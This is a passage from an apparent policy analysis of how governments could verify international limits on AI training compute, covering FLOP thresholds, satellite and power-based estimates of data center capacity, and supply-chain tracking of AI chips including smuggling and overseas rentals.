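| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Closer scrutiny or a ban | 960 | 1 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | Closer scrutiny | 50,000 | 50 |
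| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | License | 960 | 1 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Ban | 96,000 | 96 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | License | 50 | 0.05 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | Ban | 5,000 | 5 |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Registration | 960 | 1 |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Ban | 96,000 | 96 |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | Extra verification | 500 | 0.5 |
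| Aguirre | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | Ban, for running an AI system | 50,000 | 50 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues write that crossing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would bring closer scrutiny, but they also call it a ceiling. Koopmanschap, who worked on that paper, lists it as a strict limit in another paper with Barten. Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s applies to how fast a single AI system may run, not to the size of a data center. A site with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents could comply while serving many customers, as long as no single system used more than about 50,000 of them.

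The FLOP limits in the training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs low as a precaution. Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI, so a ban at that level would also have come too late to prevent them.

The lower bans are hard for a state to verify by its own observation. At 50% utilization, Horinger could complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three and a half hours. Any large data center can therefore break the lowest ban in an afternoon, and knowing its size in megawatts doesn't help a rival tell whether it has done so. A limit near 10<sup>27</sup> is easier to monitor by site size, since a five-megawatt site would take more than six years to reach it, compared with about 145 days for Horinger and two weeks for New Carlisle. Even then, a rival can tell from the building only that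 its owner is able to break the limit.

### Why the number format matters

A chip runs faster when it stores numbers less precisely. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, which uses half the space per number but can't represent such fine differences. If developers train in 16-bit arithmetic, the 16-chip cluster takes four years instead of two to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and reaching 10<sup>27</sup> in 120 days takes about 195,000 H100s instead of 96,000.

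Whether the Horinger site breaks a limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second depends on the number format used for the count. Epoch AI estimates the site's peak speed at 1.6×10<sup>20</sup> operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. If Huawei's chips also run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, its peak in that format is 8×10<sup>19</sup>, which is below the limit. Horinger crossed the limit by the 8-bit count in August 2026, when Epoch AI judges that a new building began operating. It would cross by the 16-bit count only when the next building opens, which Epoch AI expects in late December and which would raise the 16-bit peak to about 1.03×10<sup>20</sup>. If a treaty had set the limit at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s without specifying a format, Washington and Beijing could have disagreed for four months about whether Huawei was in breach, even while using the same estimate of its hardware.

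A fairly simple remedy for limits on speed is to use total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent partly through this measure. An H100 scores about 15,840 at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision, because 990 × 16 and 1,980 × 8 give the same result. Horinger's score would also be the same in both formats. A treaty would still have to name the format for chips whose speed does not double when the number of bits halves, because their scores differ between formats.

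For totals, Scher and colleagues count the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer trains with 1.5×10<sup>24</sup> operations in 8-bit arithmetic. Treating each as half a 16-bit operation would give 7.5×10<sup>23</sup>, below the level they would ban, but under the rule the developer has to count all 1.5×10<sup>24</sup>. The rule also prevents developers from excluding 8-bit operations on whole numbers, which some chips perform, on the grounds that they are not floating-point operations.

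### What to count

Even if both sides agree on the format, they have to decide which operations belong to a model. Aguirre, who works with the Future of Life Institute, gives the most inclusive definition. He starts with any computation whose result could have changed the model's output, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If a larger model produced synthetic data for a smaller one, the larger model's own training counts as well. The count extends back through earlier models to the point where a person significantly changed the material. But if a developer trains several models and people choose which to keep, the discarded ones don't count.

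A hypothetical project shows how much this can matter. A company uses 3×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train small test models, which its researchers study and discard. It uses 4×10<sup>26</sup> on a full-size model that turns out badly, and another 4×10<sup>26</sup> to pretrain the model it keeps. Reinforcement learning takes 2×10<sup>26</sup>. The company also uses 10<sup>26</sup> to generate training data with an older model, which took 5×10<sup>26</sup> to train.

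| What counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final pretraining only | 4×10<sup>26</sup> |
| Aguirre's definition | 1.2×10<sup>27</sup> |
| All computing during the project | 1.4×10<sup>27</sup> |

Under a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the company is either well within the limit or clearly over it, depending on which total is used. The two higher totals are close only by coincidence, since Aguirre's total leaves out the test models and the failed model but includes the training of the older model.

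Scher and colleagues instead define a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, and they expressly include reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. Their definition could therefore count some of the test models that Aguirre would leave out. Running a finished model to generate data adjusts no parameters, so by itself it seems to fall outside their definition. A company could keep its official total down under either definition. Under Aguirre's, it could train ten full-size models, keep the best and count only that one, although its researchers would have learned from all ten. It could reduce the total under the other definition by moving more of the work into generating data.

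Aguirre's exemption also depends on people choosing the final settings. If an automated system runs the experiments and uses their results to select those settings, the results affect the output, so by his test the experiments should count. As AI agents take over more experiments, less of a laboratory's work will qualify for the exemption, and its official total could rise even if it performs the same number of operations.

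Outside observers can't see these distinctions. A failed run uses as much electricity as a successful one, so a government that estimates operations from power use gets a total for the whole site. If it compares that total with a limit that covers only part of the work, it will overstate how close its rival has come. A deterrent threat based on outside observation would be easier to apply if the limit covered all computing at a site, but it would then also count work unrelated to training.

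Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design by Petrie and colleagues that would make the narrower count possible. A secure processor beside each AI chip would record how much computation went into every intermediate result. Each record would travel with its result, so an inspector could trace the records from the finished model back to its random starting point and add them up. The total would exclude work that contributed nothing to the final parameters. Al Ramiah and colleagues expected the hardware to need several years of research.

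## What satellites and power use reveal

Until chips can keep such records, a government that wants to measure a rival's computing has to start from outside the building. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually large and outdoors. An analyst who measures this equipment can estimate the site's electric power, and from that the number of chips. Epoch AI has published its method, so outsiders can check where errors come in. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they don't publish what they can detect.

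### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI usually starts with a lead, such as a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, and then searches the area in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including two belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while looking for one of Meta's.

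From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Chinese substations are often indoors, with only the cables showing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with nothing but trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

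The analyst then identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans. This needs images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 meters per pixel, show cleared land and new buildings but not fans. Epoch AI converts the count into heat with a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The model is based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

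One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Together they can remove an estimated 210.5 megawatts of heat, according to the model. A permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons a minute as 4,396 watts of cooling, which gives 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

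Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch AI divides by an allowance for these to get IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and the facility's total power, which Epoch AI assumes to be 1.2 times IT power at a Google site. The Omaha building should therefore have between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power. The last step converts this into chips:

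number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead here covers everything else in the data halls that draws power, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI generally uses a factor of 1.74 for chips other than Nvidia's. If each chip in the Omaha building drew 1,000 watts, a round number for illustration, the building would hold between 101,000 and 121,000 chips.

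Satellites can't photograph the chips inside a data center. When Epoch AI has no better information, it assumes that a site contains the chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate of computing speed will be wrong even if the estimate of power is correct.

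### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other figure to compare with, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. These checks probably make the model look more accurate than it is, since Epoch AI adjusted it partly to fit the same data after finding larger errors. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

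This accuracy is quite good for a regulator or an investor, but less comfortable for a government with a threshold of one gigawatt. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a site estimated at 1.4 gigawatts still has about a one in ten chance of being under the threshold. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of IT power, up from the earlier figure of 946. The site is now the largest known AI data center by power, ahead of New Carlisle. Both figures are close enough to the threshold that an error of a factor of 1.4 could put the site on the other side.

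Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings could instead lead to underestimates, because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them.

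Analysts reduce these errors by comparing sources. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some estimates were based on the cooling equipment or the chips, and others on direct reports of the site's power. A government assessing a site in another country may have fewer such reports, especially if that country publishes few permits.

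Satellite images are more dependable for checking what companies say about their progress. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that would open by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image from earlier that month, which showed that the foundations were still unfinished. By then Khazna was promising to complete an initial phase in December 2026. A government that relied on press releases might have reacted to this site more than a year too soon.

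### Horinger from cleared land to 170 megawatts

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of the method because much of what is known about its progress comes from images. According to Epoch AI, workers began clearing land in three zones on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. The West and South zones later received enough cooling equipment to indicate AI chips, but the North zone did not.

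By February 24, 2025, Building 1 in the West zone was structurally complete. Building 4 in the South zone still lacked several cooling towers, and Buildings 2 and 5 were shells under construction. A finished building can stand empty, so Epoch AI looks for signs that the cooling is running. It found them at Building 1 on June 11, 2025, twenty months after the ceremony, when some fans showed colored smears. Imaging satellites typically record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color. Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating, with 42 megawatts of IT power and about 19,000 H100-equivalents.

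An image from March 5, 2026, seemed to show water vapor over some of Building 1's cooling towers, which suggested that they were still working. Building 4 had cooling towers by then, but there was no vapor above them, a crane still stood over the building, and Epoch AI did not yet count it. By May 12, the fans on Building 4 had colored smears too and there were cars in front, so Epoch AI raised the campus total to 87 megawatts. On August 18, it saw moving fans on Building 5 and raised the total to 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

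The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to monitoring a data center after construction, because parked vehicles may be the only sign of activity. The fans and vapor at Horinger are better evidence, but they show only that a building is running, not how much of its equipment is in use. They also give only rough dates. Building 4 could have started full operation at any time in the ten weeks between the March and May images.

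Some of the Horinger estimate comes from documents. Building 2 was structurally complete by June 2026, and a local government announcement shows that its completion papers were filed around September 23. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers and expects the campus to reach 216 megawatts in late December. That figure is scaled down from the buildings' full capacity because only about 76% of the server racks in the surrounding district are reportedly in use. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's IT power for AI at up to 286 megawatts, which is close to the 284 megawatts the four buildings would have if every rack were in use (216 divided by 0.76). Two governments could therefore accept the same images and still differ by about a third, if one counted only the racks in use and the other counted full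 capacity.

### How much of the world's compute outsiders have found

Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute when it launched in November 2025 and an estimated 44%, across 86 sites, by September 2026. On December 3 Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so outsiders may have located most of the world's AI compute or less than a third of it.

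Much of the compute missing from Epoch AI's data is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and has only recently begun to expand beyond the United States. It acknowledges that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute. These gaps matter less for a trigger based on the largest single site than for one based on a country's total compute.

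But the database also depends on leads from companies, journalists and local governments, and a state with a secret project would try not to provide any. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could always find even very large data centers from imagery alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI's record mainly shows how well outsiders can measure a site once they know about it. It would take a different kind of test to show how well they could find one without leads.

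### The detection floor

The detection floor is the size of the smallest facility that outside observers can reliably find. The best public estimate is about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and it comes largely from one experiment. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to judge whether a satellite picture shows a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

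Four misses are weak evidence that the classifier can't recognize small data centers, since one that recognized half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might recognize some in that range. And its success rate on real data centers doesn't show how many warehouses or factories it would wrongly flag. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that although one study can show detection is possible at 10 megawatts, it can't rule out detection below that.

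They also work out what cooling equipment sites of different sizes would need, which gives physical reasons to expect a floor near this size. The table adds how much training each site could do in 120 days, assuming 50% utilization and one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | FLOP in 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 10<sup>27</sup> |
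| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10<sup>24</sup> |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chiller found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like the packaged units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

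A newer and much larger test suggests that recognition is harder with less sharp images. Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, assembled 18,756 Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of infrastructure from around the world and tested seven AI models on them. Data centers were among the easiest types to identify, with a score of 77.6%. The score combines the share of real data centers that a model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss more than a fifth of the data centers and be wrong in more than a fifth of its identifications.

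Even that task was easier than searching a country, because each image had a facility at its center and the models only had to choose among types of infrastructure such as airports, power plants and data centers. A government scanning a country would also have to rule out offices, hospitals and factories. If it checked 100,000 large buildings with a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 1,000 false leads. Sharper images would help, as would other sources that narrowed the search.

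The minimum size at which a site can be detected from outside strongly affects which compute limits a state can enforce that way. A rival could break a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a building that satellites might not distinguish from its neighbors. But a site just large enough to detect would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

All these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they don't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Sites with fewer than 10,000 are hard to tell from ordinary buildings even without concealment. They stress that public research on concealment is very limited and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A gigawatt data center, roughly ten times the size of the largest site in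 their analysis, would presumably be even harder to hide, so a very high threshold leaves less room for a secret violation.

### What power records and pollution add

An observer can estimate how much power a site can use from its cooling equipment, then check the estimate against information about its electricity supply. In the United States, companies normally need an air-quality permit for backup generators, and the permit documents often give their number and size. The generators can often power the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites.

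Substations can also help in estimating a site's power capacity. At SpaceXAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility disclosed that one new substation would have a capacity of 150 megawatts. Images later showed a second substation of roughly the same size. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which agreed with the utility's announcements. Estimates based on the site's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

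Utility meters could in principle reveal unnoticed AI data centers, which use a great deal of power at a fairly steady rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But steady power use doesn't prove that a site is an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines that may look similar in the records. A data center using 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. A rival government also can't read the meters without the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own power plant may take little from the grid.

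Satellites can sometimes detect on-site power plants by their pollution. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas turbines that supply Colossus 2. They used a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the contiguous United States every hour. A single reading is too noisy to use, so they averaged two weeks of readings at a time, rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, and subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines arrived. They calibrated the results against monitors at seven American power plants.

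A plume of nitrogen oxides first appeared in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour, give or take 220. By August 2026, emissions had reached about 1,250 kilograms an hour. Emissions rose later than the number of installed turbines. This suggests that SpaceXAI was running only part of the fleet for some of that time, which photographs of the turbines alone would not have shown.

The method works at Colossus 2 because most of the turbines lack pollution controls. The permit for the plant's permanent turbines allows emissions of about 47 kilograms an hour, which Gauld and colleagues say they could not have detected. Estimating megawatts from the plume would also require knowing how much each turbine pollutes per unit of electricity. A foreign observer could therefore use a plume as evidence that a site had started up, but the absence of a plume would be very weak evidence that it had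 not. The instrument used in this study does not cover China, but satellites that cover the whole world could make similar measurements.

Heat may be a more general sign of activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that infrared images could identify working data centers by their nearly constant temperature through the day. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at 3.5 meters per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists expects data center features to be visible at that resolution but lists the idea as a subject for future research.

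### Who uses the chips, and for what

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other kinds. The cooling at Horinger suggests that analysts sometimes can, because AI chips give off so much heat in a small space. Establishing who uses the chips takes other evidence. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, with 221 megawatts of IT power and about 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than at Horinger. Epoch AI says only that the chips there are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance," the company behind TikTok, so a government that wanted to warn the site's user would not be sure whom to address.

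It is also often unclear which AI developer is using an American site, because cloud companies rent out their chips under contracts that are usually secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the compute used by five leading American developers from site analysis, financial filings, companies' statements about power and analysts' estimates. Such evidence can give a company's total compute without showing which building it uses or what it does there.

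The purpose of a site is even harder to establish. DeepSeek is building a data center in Inner Mongolia that is eventually meant to draw about a gigawatt of power. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report. An American analyst looking at a satellite photograph could conclude that the site is for an enormous training run. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that DeepSeek intends to use the chips to serve its customers and currently has no plans to train models on them, but a photograph could not confirm this.

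## Counting chips through the supply chain

Even a hidden data center needs AI chips, and very few companies can make them. If a government knows how many have been produced worldwide and who owns most of them, it can work out an upper limit on a rival's compute stock, even without finding the rival's data centers. This limit doesn't show where the chips are or what they are being used for.

### Where production narrows

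As Epoch AI explains, an AI chip has two main components. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, supplies them with data. Advanced packaging joins the two through thousands of tiny connections.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic dies. It also dominates advanced packaging with its CoWoS process, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. They list only three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, is increasing its own production.

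ASML's deliveries show who can make leading chips but not how many they make. TSMC's packaging records come much closer to a count of finished chips, and memory sales provide a check on them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, uses eight stacks of HBM, so eight million stacks are enough for at most a million Blackwells. If TSMC packaged more than that, some of the memory must have come from an unrecorded source. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar check, which compares the components needed to make Epoch's estimated number of chips with analysts' estimates of component supply.

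Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which lets Epoch AI trace them in customs records, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

The United States is much better placed than China to ask for production records, because all these companies except CXMT are in the United States or in places friendly to it. China would have to rely mostly on its spies and on the large amount of information that American companies publish.

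### From total production to an upper bound

The calculation is a subtraction:

compute in unknown hands = total produced − compute traced to known owners

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) provides the best public figures. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's work to give a world total of 20.2 million "chips," of which 15.7 million belong to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others.

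The 15.7 million chips are actually H100-equivalents. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error of about one million H100-equivalents, which it described as around 5% of the total, implying a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Adding its separate estimates for the cloud company CoreWeave and for xAI gives almost exactly 15.7 million.

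| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Five largest American owners | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 million |
| China, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 million |
| Other | 3.36 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

Whether we count chips or compute makes a large difference for China, which has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, according to 何.

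On these figures, China could have held at most 4.48 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting its recorded stock and everything under "Other." The true figure is probably much lower. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia compute it can't assign, and Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. The upper bound rules out a secret Chinese stock anywhere near the size of the American one, but it doesn't rule out a secret project. The 3.36 million under "Other" would be enough for 35 clusters of 96,000, the size that can reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 120 days.

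Epoch AI also traces chips only indirectly. It has no factory records or serial numbers, so it estimates total sales mainly from chip companies' revenue and average prices, then divides them among buyers using financial disclosures and analysts' estimates. The evidence is good for CoreWeave, which publishes its power capacity and has published chip counts. Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's chips implies revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. The evidence is weaker for Google and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips but also use large numbers of their own.

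When a remainder is calculated by subtracting large numbers, small errors in those numbers can be large relative to the remainder. Epoch AI made the April error by not properly subtracting Oracle's chips from "Other." One million H100-equivalents is only 5% of the world total but nearly as much as China's whole recorded stock. The total also leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet delivered. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of recent quarterly sales.

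The figures are almost a year old, and the stock has grown a lot since. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the total for 2022 to 2025. If the share under "Other" stayed at about a sixth, that category would reach roughly 7 million by the end of 2026.

### Smuggled chips

The world total already includes smuggled chips, but lists them under the wrong owner. Epoch AI assumes that the largest American buyers kept the chips they bought and that smugglers mostly used server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. If so, correcting for smuggling moves compute from "Other" to China and leaves the upper bound of 4.48 million unchanged. The bound would be wrong only if smugglers got chips that Epoch AI credits to the named American companies.

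Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would raise China's stock from 1.12 million to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total, close to the share the customs data suggest.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, discounts them for possible errors, and scales them up on the assumption that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public, which gives 530,000 chips. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese gray market by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but each method has a very wide range.

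Two cases account for nearly 90% of the compute in the allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court. An undiscovered scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one would add about 140,000 H100-equivalents.

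Trade statistics provide separate evidence. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 and estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At one kilowatt each, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, although that range covers smuggling only up to the end of 2025. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers traded contain AI chips because the average declared value is $350,000 to $450,000 a unit.

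### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can use chips that it neither owns nor keeps in China. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so they appear in the table under American owners or "Other." *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is twice the table's upper estimate of what China owns. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

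In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, and for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS officials should learn about some of the larger rentals from license applications, though not about those that companies conceal.

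Rented chips are less suitable for a secret state project, because the host country could cut off access or inspect the data center. But a company could train a powerful model on them under an ordinary commercial contract, and a count of chips by owner would not reveal this.

### What Huawei makes

Records from TSMC and the three foreign memory makers can't fully cover China's own production. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes logic dies for Huawei with older deep-ultraviolet machines, so ASML's monopoly on the newest machines limits how good China's AI chips are but doesn't prevent China from making them.

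Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Each one is much slower than Nvidia's current chips, so the 2026 output comes to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches 6%.

Memory is Huawei's main constraint, so Epoch AI builds its estimate from the memory that Huawei can get:

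| Memory source | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips use no HBM, so a monitor who counted only HBM stacks would miss them. HBM is nevertheless supposed to be one of the bottlenecks in the supply chain.

Foreign components made the earlier chips easier to count, at least in principle. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles of foreign parts in 2026. After that, it will depend more on smuggled parts and on Chinese factories, whose records foreign governments can't inspect. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

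Even a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot of compute. Huawei's 2026 production would fill nine clusters of 96,000 H100-equivalents. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, each about half as fast as an H100, would alone fill one, though that cluster would probably need more than 120 days to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP because Huawei's software is less mature. The memory shortage is therefore a bigger obstacle to China matching the total American stock than to a single large Chinese project.

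### Small clusters and old chips

If a dangerous project comes to need fewer chips, counting them will work better than searching for buildings. A room with 100 AI chips looks like any other from above, but the chips still come from the same few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. An inspector at a packaging plant would record the same chips whether the limit on cluster size was 100,000 chips or 100. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore find no cluster size at which tracking stops working. They also note that governments could halt production as a last resort.

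Tracking would have to be extremely accurate to enforce a very low limit. If one in ten thousand of Nvidia's chips went missing in 2026, the loss would be about 2,300 H100-equivalents. That is negligible against a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but enough for 24 clusters that could each reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 120 days. Location verification, which helps regulators determine where a chip is, might reduce such losses. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in these methods among American policymakers.

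A very low limit would also make secret chip factories more practical, since simpler chips would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert factory for leading AI chips today. They expect even a factory for simpler chips would be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied.

Tracking is much less useful for chips that companies sold before tracking began. Sales records may show the first buyer, but the chips could have changed hands several times since. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to declare most of their existing chips when they join an agreement, which leaves inspectors to search for the rest by satellite, through informers and in old records. Epoch AI's ownership data begin only in 2022 and are weaker before 2023.

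Chips sold before tracking began would soon make up a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock kept growing at that rate, the untracked chips' share would fall to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But their number would fall only as they broke down or owners scrapped them, and a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's stock they make up. A tracking system that starts in January 2027 will leave more than twice as much computing power untracked as one that started in January 2026 would have.

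## One training run or a country's whole stock of chips

A government threatening a rival over AI has to decide whether the trigger is the size of a single training run, the size of a single cluster, or the rival's total stock of chips, even if it can estimate all three.

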